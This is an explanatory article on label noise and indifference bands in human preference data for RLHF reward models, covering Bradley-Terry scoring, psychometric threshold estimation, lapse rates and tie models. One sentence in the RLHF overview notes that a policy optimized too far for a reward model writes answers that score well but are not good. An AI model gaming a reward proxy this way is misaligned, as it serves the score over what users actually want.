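# Indifference bands and label noise in human preference data for reward models

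## What a preference label is and how it can be wrong

A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can read two and pick one. The companies use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

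Christiano, Leike and colleagues established the modern approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT in 2022. AI systems now produce many of the preference labels that developers train on, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

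People often disagree about which output is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 screened contractors to label data for InstructGPT and gave them detailed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which it describes as quite high. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time. If a different labeler had judged each pair, more than a quarter of the labels would have been reversed.

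Raters disagree partly because of carelessness and partly because of taste. They also disagree when two outputs are about equally good, because a rater who has to choose between them picks more or less at random. The indifference band is the range of quality gaps over which this happens.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in rhyming couplets. The other, in looser verse, is about a fish with a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new. If a rater picks the couplets, the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem.

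A preference label records less than the rater knew. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no midpoint, but, as Lambert notes, the developers reduced those answers to a winner and a loser before training. A rater with a slight preference and a rater with no doubt therefore produce the same label. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, because both answers to a factual question can be wrong and the label marks only the one that the rater found less bad.

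Teams collect comparisons in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine outputs at once, then split the ranking into every possible pair, so a ranking of nine outputs gives 36 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues let raters prefer one of two clips, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that raters said they couldn't compare.

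Developers then build the reward model, usually by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They give it the chosen and the rejected poem, each with its prompt, and adjust it so that the chosen poem tends to get the higher number. InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model on labels for about 33,000 prompts. It could then score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person had read.

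In the last stage, the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. The score only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized too far for it produces answers that score well but are not good. The goldfish label, whether right or wrong, affects this stage only through the reward model's scores.

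*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the policy on the same chosen-and-rejected pairs with a simple loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, called DPO, raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the frozen copy's, times a constant β. Lambert insists that DPO is therefore still learning a reward model, only an implicit one. Wrong labels do damage in DPO too, but they affect the policy directly instead of through a separate reward model.

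### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from picks to scores, developers need some assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing by itself.

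Write d for the difference in quality that drives the rater's choice, the quality gap. The reward model's score difference is an estimate of it. Three values fix the scale:

| Quality gap d | Chance that the rater picks the better output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% |
| 1.10 (ln 3) | 75% |

The gap is the logarithm of the odds. At 75% the odds are three to one, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10.

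Training works by making the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. For each label the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead of B by 1.10. A label in favour of A costs 0.29. A label in favour of B costs 1.39, nearly five times as much, because the model had given that outcome a probability of only a quarter. The size of the correction follows the same logic: each label moves the score gap in its own direction with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite label. So the expected label widens the gap with a force of 0.25 and the surprising one narrows it with a force of 0.75.

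If this pair receives many labels and three in four favor A, every three pushes of 0.25 toward A cancel one push of 0.75 toward B, and the gap stays at 1.10. With enough labels on a pair, the fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the vote share. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so the fitted gap also depends on labels for similar pairs, but training still fits the reward model to vote shares.

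### The indifference band

A gap of 0.1 gives the better output a 52.5% chance of winning, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. The curve rises smoothly from 50% and never reaches 100%, so it has no natural point where the rater's indifference ends.

The indifference band is the range of quality gaps around zero within which a rater's choices are less reliable than a chosen level. The usual level is 75%, halfway between a coin flip and certainty, which gives a band from −1.10 to +1.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A level of 60% would narrow the band to ±0.41, and 90% would widen it to ±2.20. A claim that two outputs "fall within the indifference band" is therefore unclear without the level. The gap at the edge of the band is the discrimination threshold, which psychologists also call the just noticeable difference.

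The word "indifference" is a little too strong. At a gap of 0.8, well inside the 75% band, a rater will still pick the better output more than two times in three. Labels from inside the band are therefore still evidence about which output is better, though weak evidence.

The unit of the Bradley-Terry score is defined by how reliably raters choose, so the 75% edge of the band is at 1.10 for every task and every group of raters by definition. Data are needed to find out how much two outputs must differ in something observable, such as the number of factual errors, before raters pick the better one three times in four, and what share of the pairs in a real dataset differ by less than that. Experimenters estimate the threshold by collecting many forced choices between items that differ by known amounts.

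### Three reasons for a surprising label

When the rest of the data favours output A, a label for B can arise in at least three ways.

The difference in quality between two completions may be too small to see. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two completions from different test versions, with very similar content. Anyone asked to choose between them will pick one, but might well pick the other the next day. The resulting label records an honest choice, even though the question hardly had a right answer.

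A rater can also choose the wrong clip by accident. The contractors in the robot and Atari experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, spending three to five seconds on each pair. At that speed, a person will sometimes look away or click the wrong side, even when one robot is walking and the other has fallen over. Christiano and colleagues argued that such errors persist however large the gap grows, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry curve predicts that they disappear. They altered the formula to assume, without measuring it, that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers pick the better clip by chance, so the curve levels off at 95%. The change also widens the band, because a rater who sometimes answers at random needs a gap of about 1.25, rather than 1.10, to pick the better clip 75% of the time.

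The remaining possibility is that the rater really prefers B. Someone who is tired of rhyming couplets will choose the looser goldfish poem today and again next week, attentively and without hesitation. That label accurately records the rater's taste but is wrong as a record of what most readers like, so whether to call it noise depends on what the label was for. Lambert's open questions about preference data include disagreement between raters and whether to treat it as noise or signal.

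The Bradley-Terry model represents all of this with one number. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the fitted gap is 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. All 100 may have found the outputs hard to tell apart and leaned slightly towards A. A may have been plainly better, with 80 raters clicking at random and splitting evenly while the 20 who paid attention all chose A, though that much carelessness is unrealistic. Or 60 raters may firmly prefer A and 40 just as firmly prefer B.

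This is a general property of the loss, and more raters would not fix it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley-Terry training fits the probability that each pair's label favors one response over the other, regardless of how that probability arose. With enough data, training finds scores that reproduce all the probabilities if such scores exist, and the nearest fit otherwise.

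The scores that best fit a set of preference labels can be badly misleading. Suppose three careful, confident raters each rank outputs A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model fits it best by giving all three outputs the same score. It would do the same for three outputs that nobody could tell apart.

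*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses voting to explain that when raters differ, the score from their pooled comparisons reflects a particular rule for combining their preferences, and that there is no neutral "human preference" for the score to recover. The survey adds that DPO has the same problem because it replaces the reward model but leaves open whose preferences count.

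If the raters could barely tell A from B, it hardly matters which one the policy learns to write. If A was plainly better and most of the raters were clicking at random, then 0.41 seriously underestimates the gap, and training favours A too weakly. If the raters were split by taste, a policy that always writes A will give 40 people in a hundred the response they like less, and a better estimate of the gap would not help them. Telling these cases apart takes more evidence than a single label per pair, such as the same rater's answer to the same pair a week later.

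## Estimating a discrimination threshold from forced choices

Psychologists first measured discrimination thresholds for lights, sounds and weights. An experimenter shows a person two lamps whose brightness differs by a known amount, and the person must say which is brighter. After many trials at several differences, the experimenter plots the share of correct answers against the difference in brightness and fits a smooth curve. The threshold is the difference at which the curve crosses 75%.

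The person has to choose even when the lamps look identical. If they could answer "about equal", a cautious person would seem to have worse eyesight than a bold one, because people differ in how readily they give that answer. With a forced choice, someone who can't see the difference is right half the time, so a score reliably above half means the person could see some difference.

### The psychometric function

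The fitted curve is the psychometric function, and its usual form is

p = γ + (1 − γ − κ) F(x; α, β),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and x is the size of the difference. F is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x grows. The parameter α sets where along the axis the climb happens and β sets how steep it is. Experimenters often use the Weibull function, F = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), though a logistic or a normal curve will also do.

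F is the only part of the curve that describes what the person can perceive. The floor is γ, the share of correct answers when there is no difference to see, which is 0.5 with two options. The ceiling is 1 − κ, which is below 100% because people blink, daydream and press the wrong button however obvious the difference is. The lapse rate is the share of questions answered at random. Half of those answers are still right, so κ is half the lapse rate, and the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed gives κ = 0.05. Many papers call κ itself the lapse rate, which makes their figures half as large.

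### Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic one

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone offered a reason for the S shape in 1927. According to his law of comparative judgment, an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. Impressions of A scatter in a normal distribution around a mean μA with standard deviation sA, impressions of B do the same around μB, and the person picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The difference between two normal quantities is also normal, so

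P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB² − 2ρ sA sB)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. In the simplest version the two spreads equal the same s and the correlation is zero, and the denominator becomes s√2.

Signal detection theory uses the same picture. It measures how well someone can tell two things apart by d′ = (μA − μB)/s, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In a two-way forced choice, the share correct is Φ(d′/√2), which reaches 75% at a d′ of 0.95. The same point on the Bradley-Terry scale is 1.10, and the two numbers differ only because the scales use different units.

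Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, treats Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model as one model with two choices of curve. If both curves cross 75% at the same gap, they stay close over most of the range:

| Gap, in multiples of the threshold | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
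| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The choice between a logistic and a cumulative normal curve hardly affects the threshold estimate. Near the threshold, the two are so similar that an experimenter would need thousands of answers to tell them apart. They differ mainly in the rate of rare mistakes on easy pairs. When the difference within a pair is four times the threshold, the logistic curve's error rate is more than three times as high. Lapses also cause mistakes on easy pairs, so data from those pairs can't easily settle which curve is right.

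### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a rater compares 200 pairs of short biographies. The two texts in each pair are identical except that the experimenter has added between one and five factual errors to one of them.

| Extra errors | Comparisons | Rater chose the cleaner text | Share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 73% |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 82% |
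| 4 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 88% |
| 5 | 40 | 37 | 92.5% | 93% |

The simplest curve to fit is the Bradley-Terry curve, p = σ(kx), where k is the quality gap that one extra error creates. This is the general formula with γ = 0.5, κ = 0 and F = 2σ(kx) − 1. Because k is the only parameter, the threshold and the steepness cannot be fitted separately.

Maximum likelihood picks the k that makes the recorded answers most probable. For this curve, that is the k at which the expected total of correct answers, each weighted by its number of errors, equals the observed total. The observed total is 24×1 + 30×2 + 32×3 + 36×4 + 37×5 = 509, and the model matches it at k = 0.51. The curve reaches 75% where kx = ln 3, so the threshold is 1.10/0.51, or about 2.2 errors.

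The standard error of k is 1/√(Σ n x² p(1 − p)) = 0.066, where the sum is over the five rows and n is the number of comparisons in each row. The 95% confidence interval for k is 0.38 to 0.64, and dividing 1.10 by each end gives an interval for the threshold of 1.7 to 2.9 errors. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the interval's width would take about 800 comparisons from the same rater. These intervals are valid only if the curve has the right shape, the answers are independent and the rater never lapses.

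### What lapses do to the estimate

Suppose the same rater also judges 40 pairs that differ by ten errors and gets two wrong through inattention. The fitted curve had predicted about one mistake in 160 at that gap. If the experimenter keeps κ at zero, the fit can account for the two mistakes only by flattening the whole curve. The best k drops to 0.45 and the threshold rises from 2.2 errors to 2.5, although the rater's ability to detect errors has not changed. If the experimenter lets κ vary, the fitted ceiling is 96% and the threshold is 2.1 errors.

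Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I* (2001), give a more extreme case. Their observer has answered 299 trials with no mistakes at the largest difference, then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. That one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56 if κ is fixed at zero, but hardly changes it if κ is free. They also simulated experiments with values of κ up to 0.05 and seven ways of spacing the test levels. Ignoring lapses moved the estimated threshold by as much as 8% of the range of differences tested and made the slope up to 30% too shallow. Collecting more data didn't reduce the bias and narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value.

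To correct this, they fit κ along with the other parameters but held it between 0 and 0.06, and they found the estimates essentially unbiased given enough trials. Prins could not replicate this in 2012. He found systematic biases in both thresholds and slopes even with κ free, especially when an adaptive procedure had set the test levels. The documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, similarly warns that data with few or no very easy trials contain almost no information about the lapse rate, and that an unconstrained fit will estimate it poorly.

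An experimenter who wants to correct for lapses has to include what psychologists call catch trials, which use pairs that nobody could miss while paying attention. A mistake on the easiest item in an experiment may just mean that the item was still hard, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that persist however large the difference grows. For example, someone who has never heard of the subject of a biography may miss ten planted errors that might be obvious to a historian.

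### Choosing which gaps to test

The example used the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes a set of gaps in advance and tests each one the same number of times. This method covers the whole curve, including the ceiling, but needs many trials. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, 120 trials were too few to estimate the threshold and slope reliably under some spacings, even when κ was a free parameter. With about 480 trials, the estimates no longer depended on the spacing.

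In a staircase procedure, the experimenter shrinks the gap after correct answers and widens it after mistakes, then averages the gaps at which the direction reversed. If two correct answers in a row shrink the gap and one mistake widens it, the procedure settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, which means that about 71% of individual answers are correct. To settle at 75% instead, the experimenter can shrink the gap after every correct answer and widen it by three times as much after every mistake.

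Bayesian methods use all the earlier answers to choose the next trial. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* traces them to QUEST, by the vision scientists Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli. QUEST keeps a probability for every possible value of the threshold, updates the probabilities after each answer and sets the next gap near the current best guess. It needs few trials because it estimates only the threshold and assumes the rest of the curve. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* notes that experimenters usually fix the slope because estimating it takes far more trials, and that a wrong slope can bias the threshold estimate. According to Treutwein and Strasburger's *Fitting the psychometric function* (1999), experimenters often have no justification for the slope they pick.

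For the biographies, the fitted curve implies that a comparison is most informative at a gap of about 4.7 errors, where the rater picks the cleaner text 92% of the time. About 133 comparisons at that gap would have given the same precision as the 200 spread over five gaps, a third fewer, although a real procedure would first have to find the gap. Choosing the gaps well saves more comparisons when the experimenter starts with little idea of where the threshold is, because a fixed set of gaps might miss it altogether.

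Adaptive procedures are also sensitive to inattention. In the simulations of *Psychophysics with children*, lapses distorted staircase averages and QUEST estimates more than they distorted a curve fitted to the answers afterwards, even with κ fixed at zero. Paid raters who work through hundreds of comparisons will lapse too, so a fixed set of gaps that includes some very easy pairs is the safer design, although it costs more.

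### A threshold from crowdworkers

Image researchers already run such experiments with the kind of online workers who label text. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues, in *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons* (2024), compressed five photographs with two methods at ten strengths to make 100 damaged images. They showed workers each one beside its original and asked which had the better quality. Workers had eight seconds to look and three more to answer.

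Jenadeleh and colleagues recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged the 100 pairs and 20 trap pairs with heavy, obvious damage twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was correct and once without. The researchers discarded workers who missed more than eight of the 40 trap questions or skipped four or more questions, leaving 149. For each photograph and compression method, they then fitted a Weibull curve to the share of correct answers against average pixel error, and took the error at which 75% of answers were correct as the just noticeable difference. For confidence intervals, they resampled the 149 workers with replacement 1,000 times and refitted the curves. Resampling workers rather than single answers lets the interval reflect how much workers differ, though the threshold still describes the group and not any one worker.

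Workers were right on 68.9% of the study pairs without feedback and 68.8% with it, and the thresholds barely changed. No one improved with practice either. This stability supports the method, since the task apparently measured something about the images and the workers' vision that feedback didn't change.

However, the fitted curves had no lapse term. Workers could miss a fifth of the obvious trap pairs and stay in the study, and missing that many implies answering at random on up to 40% of trials. If many of the 149 workers came close to that limit, the true thresholds are lower than the published ones. The researchers could have checked this because the trap pairs were catch trials, but they used them only to exclude people.

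### Text has no dial to turn

A compression program can degrade a photograph by a chosen amount, and everyone agrees that the original is better. Nobody can make an essay 10% less helpful in the same way, so estimating a threshold for text requires a substitute quantity to plot people's choices against.

**Graded edits.** The experimenter can take one response and make it worse in steps, as in the biographies. This is the closest method to controlling a physical stimulus, because the experimenter knows which text is better and by how many errors. But unlike units of brightness, errors are not interchangeable. A wrong middle name counts the same as a wrong cause of death. The result also applies only to the kind of damage tested, so a rater's threshold for factual errors can't be used to predict their threshold for a condescending tone.

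*TextSeal (2026)* comes close to this design with a single edit. It describes a watermark, a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that software can detect later. Evaluators asked people to compare watermarked text with ordinary text, and 50.9% of those who expressed a preference chose the watermarked version. The evaluators used an equivalence test instead of treating the lack of a clear winner as proof that nobody could tell the versions apart. The test starts from the assumption that the two preference shares differ by at least a set margin, and the data must rule that out. Such a test can place one edit below the threshold, but locating the threshold would require a series of larger edits. An even split is also ambiguous when nobody knows which version should win, because people may notice a change and disagree about whether they like it.

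The difference between two texts' scores on an automatic metric is a convenient axis for estimating the threshold, because software can compute it quickly. Translation researchers use chrF++, which counts the character sequences and words that a translation shares with a reference translation. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT (2026)* cites earlier work showing that people typically can't perceive a gain of less than two points. In the paper's own check, further training raised the Bengali score by 1.98 points, but the annotator slightly preferred the translations from before that training.

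That result fits the two-point rule, but it fits equally well with a metric that rewards things readers don't value. The paper raises both possibilities, but one annotator's judgments of 50 sentences per language can't distinguish between them. With 50 forced choices, the standard error on the share is seven percentage points. *Hacking Generative Perplexity (2026)* argues more generally that metrics of statistical similarity can't directly measure readability, and it collects human comparisons for that reason. If a higher score sometimes means a worse text, the curve may not rise at all, and its 75% point has no clear meaning.

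The remaining option is to fit Bradley-Terry scores to many human comparisons and use the score differences on this latent scale as the axis. This covers every quality that raters care about and needs no planted errors. *SOL (2026)* uses such a scale to test automatic metrics. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to people's judgments of text from eight combinations of a GPT-2 model and a sampling method, then checks whether each metric puts the eight in the same order.

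Using the latent scale to measure a threshold is circular, though, because the scale's 75% point is 1.10 by definition. If the raters became less discerning and the log-odds of every comparison halved, all the fitted scores would halve too. The threshold would still be 1.10, so the fit would not show the change.

Measuring the threshold against an anchor from outside the fit avoids this circularity. In the worked example, one planted error corresponded to 0.51 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the threshold of 1.10 equals about 2.2 errors. If the raters became less discerning, each error would correspond to a smaller difference on the scale, and the threshold would rise above 2.2 errors. A metric could also serve as the anchor if its differences, and not just its rankings, followed the human scores. *SOL* compares only rankings, so its correlations don't show how many points on a metric equal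 one threshold.

The best design therefore combines planted errors with a latent scale. A team could add texts with planted errors to an ordinary set of comparisons, fit one scale to all the texts, and express the gaps between the ordinary texts in units of planted errors. This assumes that a given gap is equally easy to see whether it comes from a wrong date or a difference in style.

### Why there may be no single threshold

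That assumption is doubtful. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a professor buying a laptop. Two laptops that differ only in color are easy to compare. If they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage, the comparison is hard, and the professor will choose less consistently even if one is clearly the better buy. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this effect because it belongs to a family that Si calls simple scalability, in which a choice depends only on the two options' positions on a single scale.

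Moderate utility models add a difficulty c for each pair:

P(A over B) = G((uA − uB) / c(A, B)),

where u is the value of an option to the person choosing and G is an increasing curve. If G is logistic, the choice reaches 75% when the difference in value equals 1.10 times c, so a pair that is twice as hard to compare has twice the threshold. The difficulties must behave like distances. If A is easy to compare with B and B with C, then A and C can't be arbitrarily hard to compare. Weak utility models drop that restriction. Thurstone's formula already allowed for something similar through its correlation ρ. Two versions of one biography make highly correlated impressions, which shrinks the denominator and makes a small difference easier to detect.

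If this is how raters choose between language model outputs, a threshold estimated from edited copies of one text will be too low for two independently written answers. It would also be dangerous to treat a nearly even split as a sign that the choice doesn't matter. Suppose two long medical answers differ in style and structure, and one of them gives a harmful dose that most raters overlook. The votes may split almost evenly even though that answer is far worse.

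Researchers can look for pair-dependent difficulty by checking how transitive people's choices are. Under simple scalability, if people tend to pick A over B and B over C, they must pick A over C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the two comparisons. Moderate utility requires only that they favor A over C by more than the smaller of the two margins, except when all three margins are equal. Weak utility requires only that they pick A over C at least half the time. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyzes, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Adding the log-odds of the first two pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model does, gives about 88% for the last pair, so chocolate and fruit seem hard to compare.

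The pattern may come from differences between people rather than differences in how hard the pairs are to judge. Si shows that a population of perfectly consistent people produces exactly the same numbers if 58% of them rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and 39% rank fruit snacks first, with KitKat second for 23% and M&M's second for 16%. Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on a set of judgments about image similarity, and differences between people explained the pattern better in both cases. Some patterns do require difficulty to vary between pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, at most a fifth of a population of consistent people could prefer C to A, so a vote of only 60% for A over C can't come from differences in taste alone. Si proves that this remains true when each person chooses with some randomness,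 as long as the randomness depends only on the gap in value between the two options.

Most preference datasets can't support even this test, because it needs many votes on all three pairs in a triangle. The experiments with snacks and pictures suggest that researchers should check for differences in taste before blaming hard comparisons, but neither involved a task like reading two pages of argument.

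The threshold can also depend on how good both items are. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends (2026)* refits data from people who judged which of two charts displayed the stronger correlation. The participants could detect much smaller differences between strong correlations than between weak ones. In *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compare photographs that varied in sharpness or noise, and found that the just noticeable difference changed in proportion to image quality. One added error may likewise be noticeable in an otherwise flawless biography but go unnoticed in one that already has many, in which case "2.2 errors" would be an average over biographies with different numbers of existing errors.

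Pay may also affect the threshold. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives the S-shaped curve from the assumption that telling similar things apart takes effort and that people make the effort only when the reward justifies it. It predicts that larger rewards for correct answers make the curve steeper, which lowers the threshold. This result is theoretical, but it implies that a threshold measured on well-paid specialists may not hold for hurried contractors looking at the same texts.

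Other work keeps the single scale but drops the assumption about the curve's shape. Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley-Terry model requires only that a larger gap never lower the chance of winning and that the curve be symmetric around 50%. The fitting procedure starts from ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, sorts the pairs by score difference, and merges neighboring pairs whenever the observed win rate falls as the difference grows. It then refits the scores to the new curve formed by the merged groups, and can repeat the cycle.

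The learned curve can have flat stretches, including one at exactly 50%, so the model can predict a perfect tie between two items with different scores. Such a tie could reflect an indifference band with a definite edge, but the model also predicts ties when it has too little data to rank a pair, and the flat stretch alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. In Yamasaki's tests on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results, the method improved the rankings in most cases, though repeating the cycle too many times made it fit the noise.

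Once the curve is freed, the threshold has no fixed unit until planted errors or some other anchor supplies one, because doubling every score and stretching the curve to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. The 75% point therefore no longer has to fall at a score difference of 1.10. The model also still applies the same curve to every pair, however hard the two texts are to compare.

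## Estimating the band from ties and graded answers

Many rating tasks don't force a choice. The contractors in the robot and Atari experiments could call two clips equally good, and raters of text often say whether one answer is slightly or much better than the other. These ratings give more evidence about the size of the quality gap than the winner alone, but an analyst needs a model of when people call two things equal to use it.

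The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed one in 1956. As Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, present it, a person prefers A to B only if

u(A) > u(B) + δ,

where u is the value of an option to that person and δ is a fixed threshold. If neither option beats the other by more than δ, the person reports no noticeable difference. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a semiorder.

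### Why ties don't chain

Suppose a rater notices a difference between two biographies only when it exceeds three errors. Given biographies with zero, two and four errors, the rater calls the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefers the first to the third. These ties aren't transitive, as ordinary equality is, so an analyst who gives tied outputs the same rank will go wrong as soon as the ties form a chain.

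Ties can still help to put outputs in order. The two-error biography ties with two texts that are more than δ apart, which is possible only if its value lies between theirs. Benavoli and Azzimonti use ties in this way in an invented example, in which Alice compares 19 pairs of room temperatures. She states a preference in 17 pairs and can't choose in the other two. The fit treats each tie as a requirement that the values of the two temperatures lie within δ of each other.

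Thresholds cause more trouble when a rater weighs several qualities. Suppose that the rater ignores any difference below the threshold on each quality and adds up the rest. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng worked out what follows, and Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, restates his result. With one quality, the only oddity is the chain of ties above. With two qualities, C can beat A and A can beat B while B and C tie, and if the two thresholds differ in weight, the preferences can form a complete cycle. With three qualities a cycle is possible even when the thresholds are equal. Klimenko illustrates this with options that score 1, 2 or 3 on each quality and a threshold of 1.5. Applied to text, the scores might look like this:

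| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Because the rater doesn't notice one-point differences, A beats B on tone, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on accuracy. A rater who noticed every difference and weighted the three qualities equally would call all three responses equal, since each totals six points.

A simpler habit has the same effect. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) describes a rule from Amos Tversky in which a person goes through the criteria in order and decides on the first one where the difference exceeds a threshold. A rater who puts accuracy before style might overlook a difference of one error and pick the better-written text. If three texts have zero, one and two errors, and each is better written than the last, this rater prefers the second to the first and the third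 to the second, but prefers the first to the third because a difference of two errors exceeds the threshold.

A single careful rater produces this cycle and would produce it again next week, whereas the earlier cycle came from disagreement among three raters. An analyst who screens for inconsistent answers might mistake this rater's cycle for carelessness.

### The Rao-Kupper model

Under Luce's rule, the values also fully determine every answer, but real raters sometimes call a pair equal one day and pick a winner the next. In 1967 Rao and Kupper allowed for this by adding a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model.

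Suppose that the rater perceives the gap d with some random error e, so that the perceived gap is d + e. The error follows the logistic distribution, which means that the chance of e falling below any number z is σ(z). The rater picks A if the perceived gap is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and otherwise says "about equal". A wins when e exceeds α − d, which has probability 1 − σ(α − d), or σ(d − α). The same reasoning gives the chance that B wins, and ties take what is left:

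P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

Setting α to zero removes the ties and gives back the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, build training losses for DPO from this model and set α to ln 3, or 1.10. Since σ(−ln 3) is 0.25, two equal outputs each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. At a gap of 1.10, the better output wins 50% of the comparisons, ties 40% and loses 10%.

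In this model, the tie threshold α applies to the gap the rater perceives on a given occasion. A tie is therefore possible at any true gap, but gradually becomes rarer as the gap grows. With α at 1.10, "about equal" is the most common answer up to a true gap of about 0.85.

An analyst who has pairs known to be equal in quality can calculate α from the share of them that raters call equal, t, using α = ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)). A tie rate of 20% gives 0.41, and a tie rate of 50% gives ln 3, or 1.10. Chen and colleagues assumed the 50% rate rather than measuring it. Their α happens to equal the discrimination threshold on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the model does not require the two to match.

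### Davidson's alternative

Adding the threshold also raises the odds that the higher-scoring response wins rather than loses. At a gap of 1.10, these odds are three to one in the Bradley-Terry model and 50 to 10, or five to one, in the Rao-Kupper model, because ties replace a larger proportion of the losses than of the wins.

Davidson objected to this in 1970. He started from another of Luce's principles, the choice axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on the two options and not on what else is on offer. Adding a tie button should then leave the odds of A over B at e^d. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which makes ties common when the sides are evenly matched. Together these requirements give

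P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν),

where ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, equal outputs again tie half the time, so the two models start from the same place and then separate:

| Gap d | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1.10 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 46%, 13% |
| 2.20 | 75%, 21%, 4% | 56%, 38%, 6% |
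| 3.30 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 70%, 27%, 3% |

As the difference in quality grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model. If raters almost never call plainly unequal texts equal, the Rao-Kupper model will fit them better. Davidson's ν also can't be interpreted as a threshold, since it describes how often raters declare ties but not why.

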